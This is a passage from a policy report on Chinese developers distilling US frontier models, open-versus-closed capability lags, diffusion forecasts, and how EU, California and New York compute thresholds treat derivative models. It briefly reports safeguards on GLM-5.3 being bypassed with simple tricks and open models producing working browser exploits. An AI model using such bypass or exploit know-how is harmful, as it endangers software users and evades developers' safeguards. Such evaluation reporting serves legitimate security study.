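CNAS infers that distillation brings a large benefit because capable, well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market went to great trouble to collect this data. Doing so without a payoff, it argues, "would be a remarkable strategic error". This is a good reason to believe that distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much. At $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion tokens would have cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or about 1% to 2% of the $141 million it spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. A company might reasonably spend that on a modest improvement. But MiniMax also risked losing access to Claude and provoking the US government, so it probably expected a larger gain than the price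 alone would justify.

CNAS also cites remarks by two Chinese researchers that suggest heavy reliance on distillation, one of whom urged Chinese companies to stop depending on shortcuts. It points to gains that Epoch AI measured in distilled models. The controlled experiments described earlier support that finding for smaller students. Finally, CNAS notes that China has few companies like Scale AI in the US, which pays experts to write and check training data, so Chinese AI developers may use American models for this work instead.

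Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, agrees about the data industry, reporting in his newsletter, Interconnected, that one team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor. He considers the shortage easy to fix, because the business has low barriers to entry and would grow if laboratories needed it. He therefore expects losing access to American models to be only a temporary setback. But even a temporary setback matters if a model's lead lasts only months. A supplier that can write ordinary worked examples may also take much longer to produce ones as good as a frontier model's.

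Xu also expects the loss to hurt independent companies such as MiniMax and Moonshot more than laboratories inside large technology companies, which can train on data from their other businesses. The agencies have since accused Alibaba as well, which suggests that companies with such data still have reason to distill, though Alibaba may need distillation less than the independent companies do.

The strongest support for the view that distillation is one factor among several is the developers' own technical work, such as the innovations in Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek techniques that other companies now use. CNAS replies that generating data on American machines frees Chinese developers' scarce chips for experiments. Some of what looks like good engineering may therefore depend on distillation.

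The two sides may disagree less than it appears, because the gains from distillation and from a developer's own engineering multiply. If each triples what a developer can do with its compute, together they give a ninefold gain, and removing either one leaves a threefold gain. A US official could then attribute two thirds of the result to distillation, a Chinese engineer could attribute two thirds to engineering, and both would be right. Asking for the "main reason" assumes that the credit can be divided between the two. It is more useful to ask how far a developer would fall behind without distillation, and for how long.

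### Does RL make the teacher less important?

Lambert gives the most detailed argument that distillation is becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that developers mostly use a stronger model's text in midtraining and SFT, to give their own model a first version of a reasoning style or skill. An SFT dataset typically contains about a million prompts with good answers. The developer then still has to generate and filter more data with its own model and do a lot of RL, which accounts for a growing share of the final performance.

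He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two projects that publish their data, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to adapt their training to the strongest teachers, and a smaller model often worked better. Open-weight models are now good enough to teach many skills, so a developer has less need to query Claude or GPT.

R1-Zero supports Lambert's view for mathematics and science, but its base model could already solve some of the problems. In a field where the base model almost always fails, it may not learn at all without a teacher's examples. CNAS adds that a model that has learned from a strong teacher solves more problems in RL, so it learns from more of them, and the gains carry over into the next generation of models.

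Lambert accepts much of this for new fields. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics. American models are far ahead on it, and a follower could start from a frontier model's answers. In February he had made a similar point about Claude's skill as an agent, which he thought was especially valuable to copy then but likely to become less distinctive within months. On his account, distillation is most useful soon after a new ability appears and becomes less useful as other models acquire that ability.

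Distillation can also supply tasks for RL, which weakens Lambert's argument that RL is making distillation less important. A student model has to make its own attempts, but another model can write the tasks. Anthropic reports that developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL, and Lambert says that finding good prompts and building environments for them is often the hardest part of the work. He is more sceptical about using American models to grade the attempts. He argues that nobody could afford a model as expensive as Fable for this, that graders give unreliable signals in RL anyway, and that the numbers Anthropic reported were too small for more than an experiment. The last point fits MiniMax's 13 million exchanges less well than DeepSeek's 150,000, but the grading that Anthropic described was DeepSeek's.

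### Why nobody has isolated the effect

To isolate the effect of distilled data, a researcher would train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with that data and once without, and compare the results. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because it would require the Chinese developer's base model and own training data as well as the distilled data, and records of the distilled data are scattered across several American companies. CNAS puts the cost of the training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

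If most distilled data enters in midtraining and SFT, as Lambert thinks, a cheaper version may be possible in which both runs start from the same published base checkpoint and repeat only the later stages. Each run would need a realistic amount of RL, because RL might erase an advantage that looked large after SFT or might enlarge it. The result would apply only to that base model and training recipe. The developers could run this test most easily, but they have little reason to publish the answer.

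Benchmark results alone can't settle the question either. CNAS points out that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skills are easier to copy through distillation, or because Chinese developers chose to spend limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

Models that a company withholds from general release offer a natural experiment because outside developers cannot train on their answers. If Chinese developers matched such a model about as quickly as they match released ones, its outputs were not essential, but if they took much longer, access probably mattered. Delayed or restricted releases of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could provide such cases and test Xu's prediction of a temporary setback.

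The comparison has several problems. A company can use its withheld model to train the models it sells, so some of its ability may spread anyway. A rival may release a model that is just as good. Companies are also most likely to withhold their most capable models, which would take longer to match anyway. A researcher could reduce this last problem by comparing how quickly followers catch up on a skill that only the withheld model has and on an equally new skill that customers can already use.

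Another natural experiment could compare developers. MiniMax made almost 90 times as many requests to Claude as DeepSeek did, according to Anthropic. If Anthropic has since managed to block most of this use, MiniMax's progress on agentic coding should have slowed relative to DeepSeek's. This test would fail if MiniMax moved to another teacher, or if DeepSeek had been using one that Anthropic couldn't see. Other developers' models are also possible teachers, because once one Chinese company has trained a model in a skill and published the weights, the rest can learn the skill from that model.

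## Measured gaps between open and closed models, and forecasts of diffusion

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in an open-weight model. Most estimates for 2026 lie between two and seven months. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests, and partly because they count from different dates.

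### How Epoch AI measures the lag

No single benchmark can track models for several years, because good models eventually answer nearly everything on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who took different exams. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the method estimates one number for each model, its ability θ, and two for each benchmark, a difficulty d and a slope a. In the standard form of the method, a model's predicted score on a benchmark is

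score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 8 points higher scores 83%. The procedure fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

Epoch AI then calculates the lag in three steps:

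1. For each day in the period, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI released by that day.
2. It looks back for the latest date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. It counts the days since that date, and averages the counts over the whole period.

The measured lag depends on the definition of "not significantly better". Epoch AI re-estimates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treats the open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them. This gives an average lag of four months for January to late May 2026. The lag would be six months if Epoch AI required the open model's own estimate to be higher.

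Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But that score and the 153.7 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 are both close to K2.6's. If the resamples can't distinguish K2.6 from those two models, its lag is measured from 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that score above 155, and is only two and a half months.

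The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Describing the open models as four months behind therefore makes the gap sound smaller than describing them as 8 points behind, although both figures compare the same models.

In its earlier study, from October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. That study covered almost three years, while the later one covered five months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

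### Why the true lag is probably longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and a model without enough public scores has no ECI. Both biases make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

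Release dates add to the second problem. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected security teams. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. It estimates 114 days for Mythos, counting from mid-February to the release of Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic sold more widely. A lag measured between releases leaves out such delays, except for any time the open developer also spent on testing.

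Some errors work in the opposite direction and make open models look weaker than they are. Testers often run Chinese models on servers that the developer doesn't operate, and a badly configured copy can score below the original. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such servers and made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. There is little reason to think these errors are as large as the effect of unreleased models.

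### Kimi K3: one model, many lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the model's 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. On the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of Moonshot's lag depends on the measure. The trend lines in this table cover all the leading Chinese and American models, while the other rows cover only K3.

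| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | 3.1 |
| ECI (preliminary), nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath | over 7 |

Every row except the third comes from scaling01, who prefers the ECI. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's strongest areas. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631 in a test where people vote on front-end code. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

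K3 was also weaker at long professional tasks. Fable 5 led it by 92 points on GDPval, a test of knowledge work scored with Elo ratings, which implies that Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own mixture of agent tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the software Anthropic builds around its models and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests.

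### Later releases

The third figure in the table comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each major open release, he measured the time from when a closed model on general sale first reached the same score to when the open weights became public. His index uses the same scale for every year.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind on that day |
|---|---|---|
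| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the five, matching Anthropic's Fable 5.1 when that model was two months old. But the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. On that date, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, K3.1 Pro had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. This can make estimates differ depending on whether they describe the day of a release or an average over the months between releases.

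Raschka's four other lags show no clear downward trend, but Cloutier and colleagues see one. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1, and 4.8 months in the agent era, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but three observations can't establish a law, and the third depends on the starting point. If the agent era starts instead with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests, open models took six months to catch up, and the time no longer halves.

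### Government tests, long tasks and new benchmarks

Government institutes run some tests that developers can't see in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model when the model came out in June. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and about as capable at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which is a little over four months older.

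The British results, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, show a longer lag on longer tasks. On 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short problems, and on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not led the field. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or planning. Even so, the lag it found in 2026 was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

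A lag in months can also hide a skill that a model lacks entirely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two institutes ran together in July. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

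Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, using data from the research group METR. It finds 4.4 months. Mozilla also works out what this means for the tasks themselves:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The maximum length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When closed models manage a 12-hour task, open models manage about 7 hours. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in under a year, but scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months for AI models in general, which would mean open models are catching up slowly or not at all.

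New benchmarks are harder to prepare for, and open models trail by more on at least some of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a September 2026 test in which models answered questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The gap fits the suspicion that developers tune models to familiar tests, though Chinese developers may have put less effort into visual reasoning.

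### From open weights to a home computer

Most people can't run a model like Kimi K3. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less before. In Mozilla's figures from September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

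A capability reaches people in stages, first as a paid service, some months later as weights that a company can run on rented servers, and within about a year as a model that runs on a good home computer. Small developers don't have to wait for the last stage, because they can rent machines to train and run models. Running a model at home matters most to people who don't want any provider to be able to see what they do with it.

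### A two-step forecast

Measured lags stop at the release of open weights. To forecast when many developers will have a particular capability, we have to add the time it takes to adapt a model:

time until many have it = lag until a suitable open base appears + time to adapt it

Once a suitable base model is openly available, the cost of adapting it determines how many developers can build a system with the capability. A base is suitable if affordable training can raise it to the required level, so it may be weaker than the closed model that first had the capability. The narrower the skill, the weaker the base can be.

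Less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and the arrival of an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, that could carry out the same kind of attack. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 70 days after the announcement, and GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, 59 days later. Z.ai said that the two models share the same base and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which brings the total to about 143 days. Z.ai had access to its base before anyone else and may have started early, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

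A company might want its own model to do one well-defined job as well as a closed model released today. The case above suggests a suitable base could appear in a little over two months, and AISI's short tasks suggest up to five. Adaptation might take one to three months, since MiniMax's main RL run took three weeks and Epoch AI thinks a follower needs perhaps three months to train with a newly learned method. Computing could cost between $36,000, the ceiling in Baidu's compiler experiment, and $294,000, the amount DeepSeek spent on R1. Three engineers at an assumed $25,000 a month each would add $75,000 to $225,000 over that time.

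A broadly capable system needs a base that is already good at almost everything, because training in one field does little for the others. Epoch AI's average lag between open and closed models suggests a wait of four months for such a base. The wait could be much longer after a large jump at the frontier, and scaling01 forecasts 9 to 14 months for open models to reach a level like that of Mythos Preview. A company can then use the open model as it is, or spend two or three months and tens of millions of dollars adapting it, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

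| | One narrow skill | Broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag until a suitable base | 2 to 5 months | 4 to 14 months |
| Time to adapt it | 1 to 3 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Total | 3 to 8 months | 4 to 17 months |
| Cost of adapting | $110,000 to $520,000 | nothing to $50 million |

These costs leave out failed runs and the price of data, which can be large. The ends of each range are also unlikely, since both steps would have to go well or badly together. Still, the calculation shows that the benefit of adapting a model depends on how broad the goal is, which a single lag figure hides. A company that wants broad ability gains little time, because the next open release may match its work within months, as Kimi K2.7 Code did with Composer 2. But if a company needs a model for a narrow job that open developers ignore, a suitable release may never come, and adaptation is its only route. Once one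 company publishes the weights of its adapted model, as Z.ai did, everyone else can skip the second step.

### Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both are 90% intervals). They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest run up to that point to stay at about 14 to 16 a year. These forecasts count models rather than developers, and one company can train several.

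A count of this kind is a poor measure of derivatives. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three fall below the lower line, although each was among the best models anyone could download. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, the total for Composer 2 is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it above the line even though its base is below. A version of K2.5 adapted for $100,000 would also stay below the line. The forecast is therefore a better guide to how many companies can afford large runs than to how many have capable systems.

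### How forecasts of catching up have done

Forecasts based on the lag between open and closed models track the best open-weight model, regardless of who made it or what it started from. They therefore include derivatives with published weights, such as GLM-5.3, but leave out private ones, such as Composer 2.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The line reached zero on 3 December. He warned against believing this forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on the related Progress Index, so the forecast was wrong, though the gap on that index was smaller than Dborin's 18-benchmark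 average.

By some measures, other forecasts were too slow. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that before Kimi K3, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. K3 beat Fable 5 on some tests in July, but its preliminary ECI of 155.5 was below Fable 5's 160, and the ECI trend lines roughly matched the low end of the six-to-twelve-month range. Fortune also called K3 a Mythos-level model, but the government tests a week later contradicted this, at least for hacking.

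scaling01 separates two questions that such estimates often mix up. The backward lag is the time since the frontier was where the follower is now, and for K3 it was about five months. The forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it requires a forecast. Extending the Chinese trend line gives 7 March 2027 as the date when a Chinese model will match the 161 that scaling01 estimates for Mythos Preview, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% band runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend, which is steeper, reaches that level on 23 December. The forward lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a jump, and a follower at the old pace needs more time to cover it.

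By November there were signs that this forecast was too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1, a newer model than Fable 5, on Raschka's index. But the index had also put K3 closer to the frontier than the ECI did, so scaling01's March date may still prove right on the ECI, the scale it was made for.

The date when open models catch up matters most for hacking ability, because defenders use the interval to fix flaws. AISI said in July that the four-to-seven-month lag it reported did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Applying that range to Mythos Preview anyway gives a date between early August and early November 2026. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's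 developer, and had a reason to stress how weak the model's safeguards were. Simple tricks got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

Independent evidence supports most of these claims. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. However, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Counting back from its August release, that puts it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but not as well. The simple rule of adding four to seven months gave roughly the right date for an open model that could do the same kind of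 work, but may have given too early a date for one that could do it as well.

### What would break the pattern

These forecasts all assume that companies will keep publishing the weights of strong models, and one decision by a large company can change the lag. Meta released Muse Spark, which has an ECI of 155.1, on 8 April 2026 but withheld its weights. If Meta had published them, the best open model that day would have been less than 3 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro. Instead, the best open model was GLM-5.1, which was almost 8 points behind. Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus.

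If Chinese developers closed their models, the effect would be moderate at first. In early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind closed models than the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so developers who switched would lose about that much. If nobody published a better open model, K3.1 Pro would be some 15 months behind after a year. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 suggests that open developers may become more careful as their models become more dangerous, which could lead to longer delays or closed releases.

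A growing compute gap could have the same result more gradually. Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times its figure for Kimi K2.5, yet K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Better methods and copying have so far made up for much of the difference, though how much of that is due to distillation is disputed, and they may not make up for a larger one. scaling01 calculates that Anthropic's models gain 25 ECI points a year and Z.ai's 16. A follower that starts 8 points behind and gains 16.2 a year needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader gains 25 points a year, then after one year the follower would be almost 17 points behind and would need more than twelve months to reach the leader's level at that point.

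Anthropic's rate of 25 points includes Mythos Preview. Without it, the rate falls to 18, and the gap widens much more slowly. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap has instead been narrowing since the second half of 2025, because Chinese developers have been improving faster.

AI models that speed up research would help the companies with the best models first, and those companies can use a model for months before they sell it. Even if the lag in months stayed the same, the gap in task length would grow. By Mozilla's formula, if closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means they can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If faster research cut the doubling time to 2.2 months, the same lag would mean tasks 4 times as long, so closed models could do four-week tasks when open models could do one-week tasks. Followers' research would also speed up,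 because the open models they build on would be improving too. Whether they could keep the lag at 4.4 months would depend on how much of the speed-up came from the models and how much from the chips needed to run many copies of them, since the leaders have far more chips.

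## How laws treat models built from other models

Forecasts of how fast capability spreads assume that developers stay free to adapt published weights. Governments could restrict this, but most laws on advanced AI cover only models whose training took more than a set amount of compute. Such a rule is simple to apply when one company does all the training, but when a company builds on another company's checkpoint, lawmakers have to decide whether to count only the new compute or the base model's compute as well, and which company is responsible for the result.

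### Why laws count compute

A company planning a training run knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can test the model until it exists. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the California Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria for that review, which explain much of the appeal of compute as a legal threshold. Under these criteria, a company should be able to tell before it trains a model whether the law will apply to it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

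Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third less well. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) gives two ways to estimate it. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. The architecture method uses the size of the network and the amount of training data, which outsiders can often find out. For DeepSeek's V3, an outside estimate of this kind came within about 10% of the company's own count of chip-hours.

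### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the market, which it calls providers, to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. It relaxes some of these requirements for open-weight models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

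Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this an exceptional case, and even then the modifier's duties cover only the modification. A spokesperson explained the leniency to The Stack by saying that many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own, and that small changes should not bring heavy obligations.

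A modifier that doesn't know the base's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a substitute limit, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the base poses a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, as in the earlier cost estimates, those limits come to about $7.5 million and $75,000 of compute. A company that spends $135,000, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP, on adapting a base that took 6 × 10²⁴ has used 1% of the base's compute, far below the usual one-third limit. But if the base's developer keeps its figures secret and nobody can estimate them, the same company exceeds the lower substitute limit and counts as a provider.

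The rule doesn't apply to the company that trained the original model. Anything that company later does to the model, even after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). On this reading, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by further post-training GLM-5.2's base, counts as the same model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's duties continue through both versions. An outsider who had done the same post-training on GLM-5.2 would have had a provider's duties only if the work took more than a third of the compute used to train the base.

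Because the limit is relative, it allows the most compute to those who start from the largest models. A company that adapts a base trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP can use over 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, without becoming a provider. The limit may also not apply to the total of a series of small changes. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they start from, the total almost triples, but none of them becomes a provider if each one's starting model counts as the original.

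### California and New York

SB 53 has a single compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Its definition of a "frontier model" includes the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads this as a cumulative count, in which the base model's compute counts towards the derivative's total.

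The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", which the law defines separately as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough compute on it to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. On the plainest reading, the company's own compute must meet the threshold, and the compute used to train a downloaded base doesn't count. If one company trains a base with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 6 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model, but on this reading neither company is a frontier developer.

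A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. If the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

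New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The final version uses California's test for which models are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that it applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds a few important differences from California's law, but the two laws should treat derivatives the same way. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares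 with the other two.

### Two derivatives under three laws

The first two rows of the table show the legal obligations two companies would have if they adapted the same base model, one that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. One company adds three times the base's training compute, the ratio Cursor gave for Composer 2, and the other adds 1%. The remaining rows apply the same ratios to larger bases. All rows assume that the company adapting the base can find out or estimate how much compute it took to train.

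| Base's compute (FLOP) | Adapter's own compute (FLOP) | Adapter's duties in the EU | Adapter's duties in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ (three times) | Provider, systemic risk presumed | None |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²² (1%) | None | None |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ (three times) | Provider, systemic risk presumed | None, though the total exceeds 10²⁶ |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (three times) | Provider, systemic risk presumed | Frontier developer |
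| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ (1%) | None | None |

The first adapter has duties in Europe but not in the two states. Its own compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies whether or not a regulator adds the base model's compute. To reach the states' threshold by adapting Kimi K2.5, a company would have to use 10²⁶ FLOP of its own, at a cost of about $225 million even at the favourable 25% utilisation. A company with that much money could train a strong base model itself, so the state laws are unlikely to reach anyone for adapting an open checkpoint of today's size.

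The third row shows the gap in SB 53's definitions. In the last row, the base model's developer has duties under all three laws, but only for the model it released. The company that spent 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP adapting that model, about $4.5 million of computing, can deploy its version in California without anyone having to publish a transparency report on it.

Most derivatives fall in the second row. Even a project on the scale of R1, at about 5% of the cost of V3's final run, would fall far below a one-third limit. The underlying European test is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator. The Commission could therefore in principle pursue a modification that removed a model's safeguards using little compute, but it would have to make its case without relying on its numerical rule.

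### What a distilled model escapes

Distillation is harder to fit into these laws because the student may contain none of the teacher's weights. California's definition adds up the compute a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A student that learns from a teacher's text is not a modified version of the teacher, so the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which would include the compute a teacher uses to write examples but presumably not the compute used to train the teacher.

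A small student model can fall below even the lowest European threshold, the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The Apertus students described earlier are all well below it, including the compute for the teacher's pass over their data, while their teacher is above it at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the December 2025 version of the RAISE Act also covered models made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The law defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. California's test has no such clause, so New York lost the clause when it adopted that test.

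The clause would have covered very little. Even the largest campaign Anthropic reported, MiniMax's, would probably have stayed under the $5 million threshold. Its tokens would have cost at most about $3.3 million, and one training pass over them on a model the size of M1 would have added about $200,000. The clause also applied only if the teacher model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could still have exceeded the cost threshold by having a frontier model write trillions of tokens for pretraining.

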